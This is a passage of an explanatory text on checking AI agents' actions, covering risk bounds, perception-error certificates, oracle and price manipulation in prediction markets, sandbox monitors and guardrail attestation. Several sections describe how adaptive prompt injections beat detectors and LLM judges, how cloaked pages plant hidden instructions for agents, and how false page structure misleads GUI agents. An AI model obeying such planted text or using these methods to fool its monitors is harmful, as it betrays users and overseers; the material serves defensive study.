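A simpler checker would convert each probability to yes or no before applying the rules, which can hide a large combined risk. Solko-Breslin and colleagues illustrate this with a rule from FORGE, where some rules call classifiers. One message has a 45% chance of referring to a protected company, and another has a 25% chance. With a cutoff of 50%, both count as "no", so the agent is allowed to send their contents to an outside service. But the chance that at least one refers to the company could be as high as 70%.

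Finding the exact worst case requires searching over every joint distribution that fits the bounds, and this problem doubles in size with each added fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead solve an easier problem that tracks only single facts and pairs of facts, and they prove that its answer is never below the exact worst case. So if the input bounds are right, the probability that an action the checker allows will violate the policy is no higher than the chosen limit.

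The tests used recorded agent runs from two benchmarks, InterCode and ATBench, and excluded runs too complex for an exact calculation. At each of three risk limits, the method blocked every run whose exact worst-case risk exceeded the limit, and at least 98% of its blocks were correct. A sampling method that assumed independence caught only 60–70% of the risky InterCode runs. The new method took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average, which is fast enough for most agents.

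However, the probabilities in these tests were random numbers, and a "risky" run was one with a high calculated risk, whether or not anything would really have leaked. The results show that the method computes its bound well, but they provide no evidence about real classifiers. The bound also tends to rise toward 100% on long tasks, and it reaches 100% when a task needs fifty facts that are each wrong 2% of the time.

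### Why average error rates don't cover attacks

All of these calculations start from error rates measured on some collection of inputs. Let e(x) be 1 if a model gets input x wrong and 0 otherwise, and let p(x) be the share of test inputs that are x. The measured rate is

average error = Σ p(x) e(x)

If the hotel expert misjudges 200 of 10,000 typical listings, its average error is 2%. But a dishonest owner can look for a listing with e(x) = 1 and use it if they find one, and the expert's error rate on that listing is 100%. Testing the expert on a million more typical listings would estimate the 2% more precisely but wouldn't protect the family from this owner.

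Selection can have a similar effect without any deception. Suppose the agency's agent requests ratings for fifty poor hotels and books one that passes. If each has an independent 2% chance of wrongly passing, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Recording the first rating of each hotel doesn't prevent this, because the agent asks about each hotel only once. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a related problem with models that judge whether other models' answers are harmful. It warns that methods that sample many answers may end up exploiting the judge's mistakes, even if nobody intended this.

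Solko-Breslin and colleagues explicitly assume that attackers do not influence when the tools fail. They suggest that this could hold because the classifier receives only inputs an attacker can't affect, or because it is robust to the changes an attacker can make, but they leave testing the assumption to others. The assumption is plausible for a detector of personal data that scans a company's own files, but much less plausible for a tool that reads a hotel listing. If an attacker can make every needed answer wrong, the upper bound on the total risk rises to 100%.

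Some benchmarks for classifiers also use attackers that can't adapt. The attacker in *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test of prompt-injection detectors, draws from a fixed mix of six strategies and gets no feedback. An error rate from such a test may be accurate for that mix but a poor predictor of the error rate against an attacker who adapts.

### Detectors and judges under adaptive attack

Detectors now work fairly well on injections that nobody has adapted to evade them. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 38,675 web pages with injections, most of them found on live websites, and paired each with a clean copy. They trained a small text detector that scored between 93.0 and 98.3 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. It wrongly flagged between 1.35% and 7.4% of clean pages, depending on the page format. GPT-6 Astra, the best general-purpose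 model they tried, wrongly flagged 14–15%. If a checker blocked the agent after every flag from that model, it would stop the agent unnecessarily on about three in twenty clean pages.

Adaptive attackers revise their text after each failure. When Chen and colleagues used this method against browser agents, attacks that had worked on a few percent of tasks reached an average success rate of 78.79%. That experiment targeted the agents themselves, but tests of detectors have had similar results. The adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) got past every detector tested, even when several were combined. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that the defenses that did best against fixed attacks, including the detector PIGuard, let through up to 50.0% of adaptive ones on a small Qwen model.

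Other kinds of defense have the same problem. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of eight published defenses, and *PIArena* (2026) found higher success rates for adaptive attacks against nearly every defense it tested. Detectors can still stop careless attackers with little overhead, so running one in front of a checker makes sense. But a guarantee shouldn't depend on the detector being right about a page whose author wants to fool it.

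Models that give scores have similar weaknesses, which matters for the hotel expert. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, found that models which judge images and text are highly vulnerable to attacks that raise the scores they give. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes tests of 12 models in which judges were broadly vulnerable and changing only the prompt template shifted their robustness by up to 40 percentage points. The family and the agency should therefore test the exact prompt they intend to sign, since results from another prompt may not carry over, even with the same model.

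An exact check held up much better in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested nine defense setups against an adaptive attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from models. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary program code that checked each response before it reached the user was the only defense that held, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. A program can do this when it knows which secrets to look for, but it has no comparable list for checking whether a hotel is decent.

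### Agents that misread screens

Some agents operate a computer through its screen, as a person would. They often receive both a screenshot and a text description of the page's buttons and fields. The two can disagree, for example if a price changes after the software captures the description but before it takes the screenshot.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, collected 225 such disagreements from 38 live websites. When the structure contained an outdated value, four open models reported that value 38–88% of the time, although they read 94–96% of all the live-page values correctly from the screenshot alone. The outdated-value estimate rests on only 42 cases. In a separate test with edited pages, GPT-5.4 followed the false structure in 51% of the cases where it had read the screenshot correctly. Human annotators given both sources followed the false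 text only 3% of the time. None of the models is among today's strongest, so current agents may do better.

A single misreading can make an agent fail a whole task. The researchers gave agents a false structure at the first step and accurate information afterwards. When a task needed at least two steps and the agent followed the false text, it recovered in at most 3% of cases, because the wrong click had taken it somewhere it couldn't get back from.

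*Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) treats misread screens as a security problem. An agent may intend to click "Acknowledge alert" but click a button that resets an administrator's credentials, because it misread the screen, someone altered the screenshot, or the display changed before the click. A rule about tool arguments can't prevent this, because the tool call contains only coordinates such as (450, 320).

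Their safeguard therefore classifies the part of the image under the click and the agent's stated reason for clicking, and blocks the click if either looks dangerous. In simulated clicks on 260 real screenshots, the best version missed 12.6% of the wrong clicks and blocked 11.2% of the correct ones. The safeguard sits outside the agent, so a confused agent cannot override a refusal. But it is still a classifier, and Liu and colleagues do not model attackers who try to fool it.

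### A bound on perception errors

Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Hallucination as Exploit*, limit the damage from misreadings by not accepting the agent's own description of a screen as evidence. Each kind of tool call requires certain facts, such as that a button with a certain label exists where the agent wants to click. Separate programs, called verifiers, extract these facts from the page's structure and from text recognition on the screenshot, and issue certificates for them. A gate allows the call only if every required fact has a certificate. A certificate records which verifier supports the fact and with what confidence, but it is not a claim that the fact is true.

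The bound on the probability that the gate allows a call because of an unsupported claim is

P(wrong permission) ≤ δ_schema + δ_impl + Σ εₚ

Here δ_schema is the probability that the list omits an important fact, δ_impl is the probability that something bypasses the gate, and εₚ is the probability that a verifier certifies the unsupported fact p. The sum runs over the unsupported facts that the call needs. If there are three, with error probabilities of 2%, 3% and 1%, and the other terms are zero, the bound is 6%, as in the deposit example. The bound holds even if the errors are not independent, but the rates must hold for the inputs that actually occur, including those an attacker chooses.

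Requiring several verifiers to agree can lower εₚ. If two verifiers each wrongly accept a fact 2% of the time and their errors are independent, both do so 0.04% of the time. Zhang, Zheng and Yang assume pairwise independence for this result, which is enough for two verifiers. With three or more, the product of the error rates can be too low unless the errors are fully independent. They acknowledge that the product is also too low when an attacker controls both the structure and the pixels of a page, as a website's owner normally does. For such cases, they rely on information from outside the page, such as the browser's record of which site it came from.

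After four repairs to the verifiers, none of 1,700 attacks in 17 categories got past the gate, which puts the 95% upper limit on the attack success rate at 0.22%. Before the repairs, 15% got past. When GPT-5.4 acted as the judge instead, five versions of the setup allowed 79–99% of unsafe actions. The 0.22% limit applies only to attacks like those tested, and an attacker could try one outside the 17 categories.

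A certificate can stop a wrong click without helping the agent find the right one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested four open models in four setups on web tasks where the page structure gave a button the wrong label. The test used a simplified certificate check that looked at the pixels around the proposed click.

| Added measure | Agent acted on the false label | Agent failed to click the right button |
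|---|---|---|
| None | 93–98% | 96–100% |
| Instruction to trust the screenshot | 92–97% | 95–100% |
| Certificate check that refuses on a mismatch | 22–38% | 96–100% |
| Same check, then a search of the screen for the right button | 28–43% | 56–75% |

The instruction barely helped because these agents chose buttons from a list built from the faulty structure. The certificate check refused 59–77% of the actions where the sources conflicted. This prevented many wrong clicks, but the agents completed almost no extra tasks. Searching the screen again let them complete some of the unfinished tasks. This took about two extra model queries per action on simple pages and up to 5.5 on crowded phone screens.

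## Facts from web pages, price feeds and physical sensors

A program that checks an agent's claims against the screen can confirm that a weather page shows 22 degrees, but not that it is 22 degrees outside. The figure has usually passed through several organizations before it reaches the page, and the agent's developers control none of them.

Some of the best-documented failures of this kind come from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay one dollar if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. On Polymarket, one of the largest, blockchain programs pay the winners automatically. These programs can't open a web page or read a thermometer, so they depend on an oracle, a service that reports outside facts to them. A payout program works much like the checker in an agent safeguard, because both apply a fixed rule exactly to the facts they receive. None of the accounts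 of the market cases below mentions an AI agent, but the cases share this structure, and the money at stake gives people a reason to interfere.

### From a thermometer to a payment

Polymarket offers daily contracts on the highest temperature in Paris. In early April 2026, it settled them with readings from a station at Charles de Gaulle Airport that belongs to Météo-France, the national weather agency. Everhem's *Why Polymarket Traders are Using Hairdryers to Rig the Weather*, a company blog post, describes how a thermometer takes a reading, Météo-France records and publishes it, the website Weather Underground republishes it, and the payout program acts on it.

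Engineers could authenticate nearly every link in such a chain, although few real chains have all of these protections:

| Link | What authentication can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Air to thermometer | Nothing, since air carries no signature | Whether the air at the sensor is like the air around it |
| Thermometer to weather agency | This device sent this reading, and nobody changed it on the way | Whether someone heated, moved or damaged the device |
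| Agency to website | The agency published this figure | Whether the agency had screened out bad readings |
| Website to oracle | This site sent this page at this time | Whether the site copied the figure correctly, and whether other visitors get the same page |
| Oracle to payout program | This oracle reported this figure | Whether the oracle used the right page for the right day |

Let T be the temperature of the air around the airport, x₁ the thermometer's reading, and xₙ the figure that reaches the payout program. The total error has two parts:

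|xₙ − T| ≤ |xₙ − x₁| + |x₁ − T|

Signatures on every link, together with honest copying, can reduce the first part to zero, but they don't reduce the second part, the difference between the reading and the actual weather.

### Two temperature spikes in Paris

The station's automatic temperature readings suddenly rose by 4°C on the evening of April 6, 2026, and by 5°C on the evening of April 15, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Each spike set the site's high for the day. On April 15, the temperature had reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and was falling when the readings jumped from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. The recorded humidity dropped abruptly at about the same time.

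Bets on the two days came to about 1.4 million dollars, and each day drew more than double that month's usual amount for Paris temperatures. On April 15, one trader bet 119 dollars that the day's maximum would not be 18°C and made a profit of 21,398 dollars, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). Each winning contract pays a dollar, so the trader must have bought about 21,500 of them at roughly half a cent each, which means other traders evidently considered 18°C almost certain. DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather* describes an account less than a month old that turned 735 dollars into nearly 14,000 on April 6 by betting on a maximum of 21°C. But *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, gives the winning temperature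 that day as 22°C.

Large wins don't prove that anyone caused the spikes, because a market that offers long shots every day will sometimes pay out on one. Stronger evidence of interference comes from nearby stations and the instrument itself. NPR reported that the analytics firm Bubblemaps found no other station in the area had recorded the jump. Météo-France's technicians inspected the station, and the agency then filed a complaint with the airport police about tampering with an automated data processing system. It told DL News that the complaint was based partly on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments", but its spokesperson declined to give Insurance Journal any details.

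The story that someone used a hairdryer comes from guesses on internet forums. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies weather data for insurance policies, told DL News that a portable heat source near the sensor could raise its readings by several degrees within minutes. He did not claim to know what had happened.

The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on May 4 and assigned it to a specialized police office, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a July notice from the French gambling regulator, ANJ. The regulator still wrote only that sensors "may have been hacked", and no suspect, charge or confirmed method appears to have become public since. The spikes, the payouts and the complaint are established, but deliberate tampering remains a well-supported allegation. The regulator also noted that Polymarket did not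 verify the identity of its French and European users, which presumably makes it harder to identify who collected the money.

### A correct payout on a false reading

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that someone did heat the sensor. Let M be the day's highest temperature, in whole degrees, in the source that the betting contract names. The rule for the 18-degree contract is:

if M = 18, pay everyone who holds "Yes"; otherwise, pay everyone who holds "No"

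On April 15, M was 22, so the program should have paid the holders of "No", and it did. A proof that the program follows this rule would still have been valid that evening, because the rule refers to M and not to the weather itself. If someone warmed the air around the thermometer, the thermometer may still have measured that air correctly. Fidelity would then have failed because the air at the sensor didn't represent the weather at the airport, and no software in the chain observes whether it does.

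The choice of statistic made the rule easy to exploit. A daily maximum depends on a single extreme reading, so a few minutes of false data can decide it. If the readings were 5°C too high for 12 minutes, they would raise the day's average by only

5 × 12 / 1,440 ≈ 0.04°C

Someone would have to keep the sensor 5°C too warm for almost five hours, probably in view of airport staff, to raise the daily average by 1°C. Bettors may prefer a maximum because it is easy to understand, but a developer writing a rule for an agent can often choose either a maximum or an average.

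People outside the payout system quickly noticed the spikes. Members of Infoclimat, a French climate association, reported them to Météo-France, as did Hallali, whose company certifies insurance for clients at the airport. These policies pay when a measurement meets stated conditions, without proof of loss, so an AI agent that handled such claims would depend on the same thermometer. Hallali also told Insurance Journal that pilots and air traffic controllers use the station's data for takeoffs and landings. One sensor can therefore supply data to many systems whose designers don't know of each other.

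On April 19, Polymarket switched from the suspect instrument to a station at Paris-Le Bourget Airport. But Hallali told DL News that weather stations are not designed to resist deliberate interference, and that presumably applies to the new one too.

The family's travel contract has a similar automatic payment, this time with an AI agent on one side. Once the agency's agent proves that the work is complete, the Airlock releases the agency's fee without asking the family. Ciliberto and colleagues intend this to stop clients from withholding money that the agency has earned, but it also means the family can't point out a wrong record before the fee is released. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest naming someone responsible for each condition, which could work for a booking service under contract. This would be harder with a public thermometer, because a weather agency that publishes readings for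 pilots has no obvious reason to guarantee them for strangers' payments.

### What a proof of web origin establishes

Cryptographers have improved the link from a website to a checker more than the other links. When a browser opens a page over a secure connection, the server proves its identity with a certificate, and the two sides agree on secret keys. The keys hide the page from others and let the browser detect changes. But both sides hold the same keys, so the browser could have produced any of the server's messages itself. A saved copy of the session is therefore evidence only to the person who made the connection. For example, an agent that has to show a checker that a hotel's website lists a room at 540 euros could forge the page.

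Town Crier, which researchers at Cornell University introduced in 2016, solves this by running a small program inside an enclave, a protected part of an Intel processor that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The program opens the secure connection, picks out the requested fact and signs it. Attestation links the signing key to that exact program, so anyone who trusts the hardware can conclude that the fact came from the named website. The computer's owner can still block a report but can't change one without breaking the enclave's protection. However, researchers have extracted secrets from such enclaves several times.

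DECO, published in 2020, avoids the special hardware by splitting a key between two parties. The prover wants to show what a website sent, and the verifier wants to be convinced. Together they set up one connection that looks to the server like an ordinary visitor. The key k that protects messages against forgery exists only in two parts,

k = k_P + k_V

with k_P held by the prover and k_V by the verifier. Neither part is enough to forge a message. When the encrypted reply arrives, the prover first commits to it, which means fixing it in a way that doesn't allow later changes. Only then does the verifier hand over k_V. The prover can now check and read the page, but it is too late to invent a different one. Finally, the prover can give a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about the page is true without revealing anything else on it. For example, a customer could prove that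 a bank's page shows a balance of more than 5,000 euros and keep the exact balance private.

Later systems, such as TLSNotary's current protocol and commercial services sold as zkTLS, have the same aim. In some of them, the verifier relays the encrypted traffic between the prover and the website, so it keeps its own copy of what the server sent. Most of these systems work without the cooperation or knowledge of the website's operator. If the verifier passes its conclusion on to others, they have to trust that it didn't collude with the prover.

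In all these designs, the proved statement has roughly this form:

the server for domain d sent a page m at time t, and φ(m) is true

Here φ is a property of the page, such as "the listed maximum is 22°C". On April 15, an honest prover could have proved this about a page with the Paris temperatures, because the page listed 22°C. As with an authenticated reply from a booking service, the proof establishes what the message says but not whether it is true. For example, a hotel's description of itself can be authentic even if it is false.

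The prover also chooses what to prove. Suppose a website shows 22°C for ten minutes and then corrects it to 18°C. A dishonest agent could prove the first version and never mention the second. A policy that relies on such proofs should therefore specify which page counts and at what time, rather than leaving the choice to the agent. With those details fixed, a proof of origin prevents an important attack, in which the agent submits a page it invented.

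### Moving the price that a feed reports

A price can be authentic and accurate and still result from manipulation. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, studied a Polymarket contract that pays a dollar if bitcoin is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. The contract was settled using a single reading from Chainlink, an oracle that averages prices across major exchanges. Someone who holds the contract can buy bitcoin seconds before the close to push the price above its starting level, then sell the bitcoin.

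This pays if the gain on the contracts exceeds the cost of the push:

N × Δp > K

N is the number of contracts held, Δp is the increase in the chance of winning, and K covers trading fees and the loss from reselling the bitcoin after its price has dropped back. The study gives some idea of Δp: when the two sides had nearly equal odds and a large late push favored the less likely side, that side won 65% of the time, compared with 41% in normal windows. If the push caused the whole 24-point difference, and if K were 600 dollars (an invented figure), anyone with more than 2,500 contracts would gain on average. About 105,000 contracts changed hands in a typical window. Trading on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, amounted to about 3.15 million dollars in the same five minutes, but a manipulator needs to move that market only slightly and briefly.

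Dai and colleagues found signs of this starting when the contract launched on February 12, 2026. Net order flow on Binance, the difference between buying and selling, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each window. The increase was about 3.9 times as large in windows that were still nearly even, where a push matters most. In those windows, about a quarter of the final price movement reversed within ten seconds. If traders had been reacting to real news, the new price should have lasted. The suspicious windows were also disproportionately common at night and on weekends, when the same amount of money moves the price further.

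These measurements use Binance's price as a stand-in for the oracle's. Binance's price is usually very close to Chainlink's, but it ended on the same side of the threshold as the official result only about 85% of the time.

The researchers classified about 1,600 windows over about two months as manipulated because those windows had the most unusual trading in their final seconds. A side with a 90–100% chance just before the close lost 1% of the time in normal windows, but 34% of the time when a push went against it. The researchers attribute $8.2 million in profits across the manipulated windows to 821 of the roughly 243,000 accounts that traded the contract. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million, and professional market makers lost $0.6 million.

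The 8.2 million is the least certain of these figures. Dai and colleagues identified the manipulators by their profits in the suspicious windows, without observing anyone's intentions, so the group will include some people who were merely lucky. They considered whether the late trades could be innocent hedging, in which a market maker who has sold the contract buys bitcoin to limit the risk. This seems unlikely, because a nearly decided contract leaves almost no risk to hedge, and a hedge would normally build up over the whole window. The accounts are pseudonymous, so the study doesn't establish whether an AI agent controlled any of them.

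A change in the rules provided a useful test. After press reports about the study, Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, taken over the final 60 seconds from August 14. A push that lasts ten seconds now moves the settlement price by only

10 / 60 = 1/6

of its size. In the 79 days before the change, the same method of selection had picked out 921 accounts with combined profits of 7.4 million dollars in manipulated windows. In the 79 days afterwards, those accounts made 8,000 dollars. Lucky winners would also have stopped winning, so this comparison isn't decisive by itself. But the remaining late pushes also stopped changing results, and an unlikely side with a push behind it now wins no more often than in a normal window. That is hard to explain by luck. A fifteen-minute version of the contract had shown hardly any manipulation even before the change, probably because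 a push of the same size is less likely to decide the result over a longer window.

The oracle in this case reported prices at which people really traded. If the rule requires only the price at one instant, the record is faithful but inadequate, since a price that someone can pay to move for ten seconds is a poor measure of what bitcoin is worth. If someone heated the sensor in Paris, that case was similar in that a brief local disturbance determined a figure meant to describe something larger. If an agent's policy lets it sell an asset only above a certain price, anyone who profits from the sale and can briefly push the price above that level could exploit the agent in the same way.

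### Facts that someone has to interpret

A program can fetch a temperature or a price, but determining whether two governments have reached an agreement requires reading and interpreting documents. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes obtaining a proposed answer from validating it. Automatic feeds like Chainlink's can do both, but only for questions that fixed data sources can settle. The prediction market Kalshi has its own operators decide the answer. Polymarket uses a system called UMA, in which anyone can propose an answer and post a deposit. The answer stands if nobody challenges it. Otherwise, people who have staked UMA's tokens make the final decision by vote.

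In March 2025, a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April had about 7 million dollars in trading volume. According to Liu and colleagues, public evidence showed that no qualifying agreement had occurred. Someone still proposed "Yes", someone else challenged it, and the vote confirmed "Yes". Authentic web pages would not have helped, because the voters accepted the wrong answer even though the correct information was public.

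In systems like this, the winning vote defines the correct outcome, much as the appointed expert's rating does in the family's travel contract. But the voters may have bets on the question. Once the true answer is clear, contracts on the wrong answer trade for almost nothing. Someone who buys them at 2 cents and gets the vote to go that way receives a dollar for each. UMA relies partly on the expectation that a corrupt vote would make the voters' tokens less valuable. Liu and colleagues object that this loss has no fixed relation to the gain from a particular market, and that it doesn't compensate the traders who were cheated.

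The mineral market alone doesn't show that anyone manipulated the vote, since voters can also misread a rule. Honest mistakes are common in this system. In the data that Liu and colleagues examined, more than half of challenges concerned answers proposed before the market was due to be resolved. An agent that reads the news and reports whether an event has happened could make the same mistake, for instance by treating an announced deal as signed.

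Interested parties can also pressure the publisher. Insurance Journal mentions an Israeli journalist's claim that Polymarket users pressured him to change a story about missile strikes outside Jerusalem. If such pressure succeeded, the newspaper's website would serve the altered article, and a proof of web origin would still correctly confirm its source.

### Pages that treat agents differently

The cases so far assume that every visitor gets the same page, but a web server can choose its reply based on information about the visitor. The request normally names the browser or program that sent it and comes from a network address that may belong to a known AI company. Once the page loads, its scripts can also check for signs of automated control. Website owners have long used such information to show search engines one page and people another, a practice called cloaking. In 2025, the security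 researcher Shaked Zychlinski described a cloaking attack on AI agents, in which a website recognizes the agent and sends it a page with hidden instructions, while people who visit the same address get a harmless page.

Cloaking can also feed an agent false facts without giving it any instructions. Suppose the kettle shop's policy lets its agent order heating elements only from suppliers whose website lists a current safety certificate. A dishonest supplier could include a certificate number only in the page it sends to agents. The agent would correctly report what it read, and the checker would allow the order. A prompt injection detector would find nothing, because the page contains no command. If the manager later opened the website, she would find no certificate and might conclude that the agent had made it up.

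A proof of web origin wouldn't prevent the order, but it would preserve evidence that the supplier's server had sent that page, which the supplier could not easily deny later. The shop could also fetch the page again through an ordinary browser and compare the two versions. This catches a careless supplier, but a server that detects that the second visit is a check can send the same false page again. Some differences are also legitimate, since many websites vary prices by country or show members a discount. "The price on the website" may therefore not be a single fact, so the policy needs to specify which visitor's price counts.

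A page can mislead agents even when the server sends everyone the same content. Agents often trust a page's underlying structure over its visible image, as the tests of misread screens showed, so a website owner can put a false value where agents will read it and few people will look.

Some website owners object to scrapers, programs that collect web pages in bulk, and deliberately feed them useless material. In March 2025, the internet company Cloudflare introduced AI Labyrinth, a feature that leads unwanted scrapers through a series of linked AI-generated pages. Cloudflare said it fills these pages with real scientific facts to avoid spreading misinformation. Other tools generate nonsense, and a website owner could instead serve plausible but false prices or addresses.

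When a scraper copies a false fact from a cloaked page into a database, the fact can mislead many checkers for months, whereas an agent that visits the page itself gets the wrong fact once. The database entry may correctly give the website's name and the date without recording that the owner meant the page for unwanted bots. A developer who needs such data for a policy would do better to license it, even at some cost, because the supplier then has a reason to send the same figures it shows its customers.

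## Sandbox monitors and certificates that a check was run

When an agent tidies a folder, its checker can run on the same computer and inspect the files directly. Errors then have far fewer ways to enter the information being checked than if it came from a website or a thermometer. But a file system stores names, dates and account numbers, and the rules people care about often depend on other facts, such as whether anyone still needs a file.

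### What a monitor observes and what it infers

A program opens files, starts other programs and connects to network addresses by making system calls to the operating system. A sandbox monitor can record or block these calls.

| Subject | What the monitor observes | What it has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Path, size, dates, owner's account, contents | Who wrote the text and whether anyone needs it |
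| Processes | Which program started, with which arguments | Why the agent started it |
| Network connections | Address, time, amount of data | Who runs the server and what they do with the data |

*AgentSight* (2025) describes a monitor designed to narrow this gap. It uses eBPF, which runs small programs inside the core of the operating system. Like the visiting programs in Necula and Lee's work, these programs must pass a safety check before they run. The monitor records system calls and also intercepts the agent's encrypted traffic to determine what the agent is trying to do. An auditor could then match a deleted file with the message in which the model explained the deletion. But that message is only the model's own account. If planted text has led the model to treat a file as a duplicate, the monitor will correctly record the model's stated reason even though that reason is false.

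### Deleting drafts older than 30 days

Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, works through a case in which a user asks an agent to delete drafts older than 30 days from her project notes and merge the rest into one document. The agent may delete a file only if Lean can establish that

file exists ∧ age > 30 days ∧ owner = user ∧ path is in sandbox

In this invented example, the agent proposes nine deletions. The checker allows it to delete a 52-day-old file of meeting notes. The agent also mistakes a design document in a shared folder for a draft and proposes deleting it, but the checker blocks this because the file belongs to the team. In total, seven deletions go ahead and two fail.

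The checker works from a record that lists a timestamp, the content and an owner for each path. It therefore has a source for most of the user's instruction, but not all of it:

| Part of the task | Source | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Older than 30 days | The file's timestamp | Other programs can change it |
| Owned by the user | The file's owner field | It names an account, which may hold a copy of somebody else's work |
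| Inside the sandbox | The path | A folder in the sandbox may be a link to one outside |
| A draft | None | The agent decides, and the rule doesn't check |

The missing condition that matters most is that the file must be a draft. A finished report that is 52 days old and belongs to the user meets all four conditions in the formula, so the agent is allowed to delete it. This is a failure of adequacy, and the obvious repair is to add the condition, which requires a new input. The developer could look for the word "draft" in the file name, which depends on how carefully people name their files, or use a classifier, which will sometimes be wrong.

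A file's modification date can be wrong. On most systems, a program running under the owner's account can set it to any value, and synchronizing programs do this to keep the original dates when they copy files between computers. Suppose the user rewrites a note on her laptop on Tuesday. A faulty synchronizing program copies the new text to the computer where the agent works but leaves the old date. On Wednesday, when that date is 52 days past, the agent proposes deleting the note. Lean correctly proves that 52 > 30, and the agent deletes a note that the user rewrote the day before.

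In general, if the recorded date is e days too early, the rule allows the agent to delete files whose true age is more than

30 − e days

Here e is 51, so even a new file with this error counts as old enough to delete. The opposite error, making files look too new, is safer. If the program stamps every file with today's date, the agent can't delete anything for a month, and the user will probably notice.

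Unix systems also record when a file's data or metadata last changed, and ordinary programs can't set this time directly. A stricter rule could require both dates to be more than 30 days old. This would protect the rewritten note, but it would also block the deletion of old files recently restored from a backup.

Koomullil's design also checks the result of each action, in this case that the file is gone and the rest of the record is unchanged. That check would pass too, because it covers only the computer where the agent works. It wouldn't detect the synchronizing program removing the note from the laptop a minute later.

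Koomullil tested similar rules with real files in a small sandbox. GPT-5 ignored more than 95% of the planted instructions in a preliminary check, so he inserted 18 unsafe actions directly into the agent's runs. The Lean-checked rules blocked 12 of them, a list of forbidden command patterns blocked 5, and neither blocked any of 6 legitimate destructive actions. The Lean-checked rules missed six unsafe actions because the rules permitted them. Five were deletions within a limit of five, and the sixth moved a recently changed file, which was allowed because the rule for moving files had no condition about dates. The test files presumably had correct dates and owners, so the result doesn't show how often wrong metadata would let an unsafe action through.

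The proofs behind these rules use no axioms. Koomullil explains that this means only that Lean computed the stated property correctly, not that "owner = user" captures what the user wanted to protect.

### Commands whose effects the checker can't determine

The effect of a delete tool is clear from a command such as "delete notes.txt", but many agents also have a shell, which runs any command the operating system accepts. The effect of "run cleanup.sh" depends on what the script contains, and the script may download and run another one. No checker can work out in advance what every possible script will do.

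LeanGuard, the checker that verifies calls against a company's records, refuses a call if it can't determine the effect. In tests on DTap, the benchmark of deliberate attacks, Sankar and colleagues counted 5,792 such refusals:

| Kind of call | Refused | Typical reason |
|---|---|---|
| General shell commands | 2,728 | A command can do almost anything |
| Stock and option trades | 1,143 | The order states no price |
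| Changes to telecom records | 1,082 | The call is ambiguous or changes fields nobody has reviewed |
| Other file tools | 222 | The arguments go beyond the forms LeanGuard understands |
| Medical, customer-service, legal and travel tools | 617 | Nobody has described the tool's effects, or it has unknown arguments |

About 40% of these calls occurred in tasks without an attack, so an undetermined effect is weak evidence of bad intent. Most often, the agent has chosen a tool more general than the task needs.

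The alternative is to guess. Let p be the probability that a command is harmful, B the benefit of running it if it is harmless, and H the damage if it isn't. Running it is better on average if

(1 − p)B > pH, or p < B / (B + H)

If a harmful command does 199 times as much damage as a harmless one does good, the checker should run a command only if the probability p that it is harmful is below 0.5%. Few developers could estimate p that precisely for arbitrary scripts, especially when an attacker may have chosen the command. For a shell with access to important files, refusing by default seems better.

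Refusing these calls appears to have blocked little legitimate work in the LeanGuard tests. An undetermined effect caused the first refusal in only 67 of the legitimate cases that agents lost, and 60 of those were in finance, where the checker can't compare a trade with a spending limit if the trade has no stated price. In the file-system tests, an undetermined effect caused the first refusal in only 5 of the 95 lost cases, and an unauthorized write caused it in 85. But the file-system deployment was read-only, so an agent with permission to write might lose much more work.

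Developers can reduce refusals by describing narrower tools. LeanGuard already accepts some forms of the standard commands for finding and editing files, because Sankar and colleagues described what those forms do. A monitor could also run a command on a copy of the files and check what changed. That would work for a script that only renames photos, but if a script sends an email during the trial, the monitor can't take it back.

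### Evidence that a guardrail ran

A company can check that its own monitor is switched on, but a customer who talks to the company's agent over the internet has to take the company's word for it. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses hardware attestation to give the customer better evidence that a guardrail, a program that screens what an agent does or writes, is running.

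The developer combines a public guardrail with a public wrapper program, which handles everything that goes into and out of the agent. A cloud server loads the wrapper into an enclave, the kind of protected area that Town Crier uses to report facts from websites. The server computes a hash of the wrapper and guardrail, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. The developer then loads the agent itself, which can stay secret. When a user sends a message x, the wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and produces a response r. It also obtains a signed document that contains

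m = the hash of the wrapper and guardrail
d = Hash(x, r)

Jin and colleagues used Nitro Enclaves, a service from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. According to AWS, each enclave has six such measurements, the first of which is a hash of its image file.

The user checks that the signature traces back to AWS, that m matches the hash she computes from the public code, and that d matches her question and the answer she received. If all three checks pass, she knows that this version of the guardrail ran when the agent produced this answer, as long as AWS measured the code correctly and kept its signing key safe. In tests, these checks caught all 10 modified guardrails, all 100 altered documents and all 100 altered responses.

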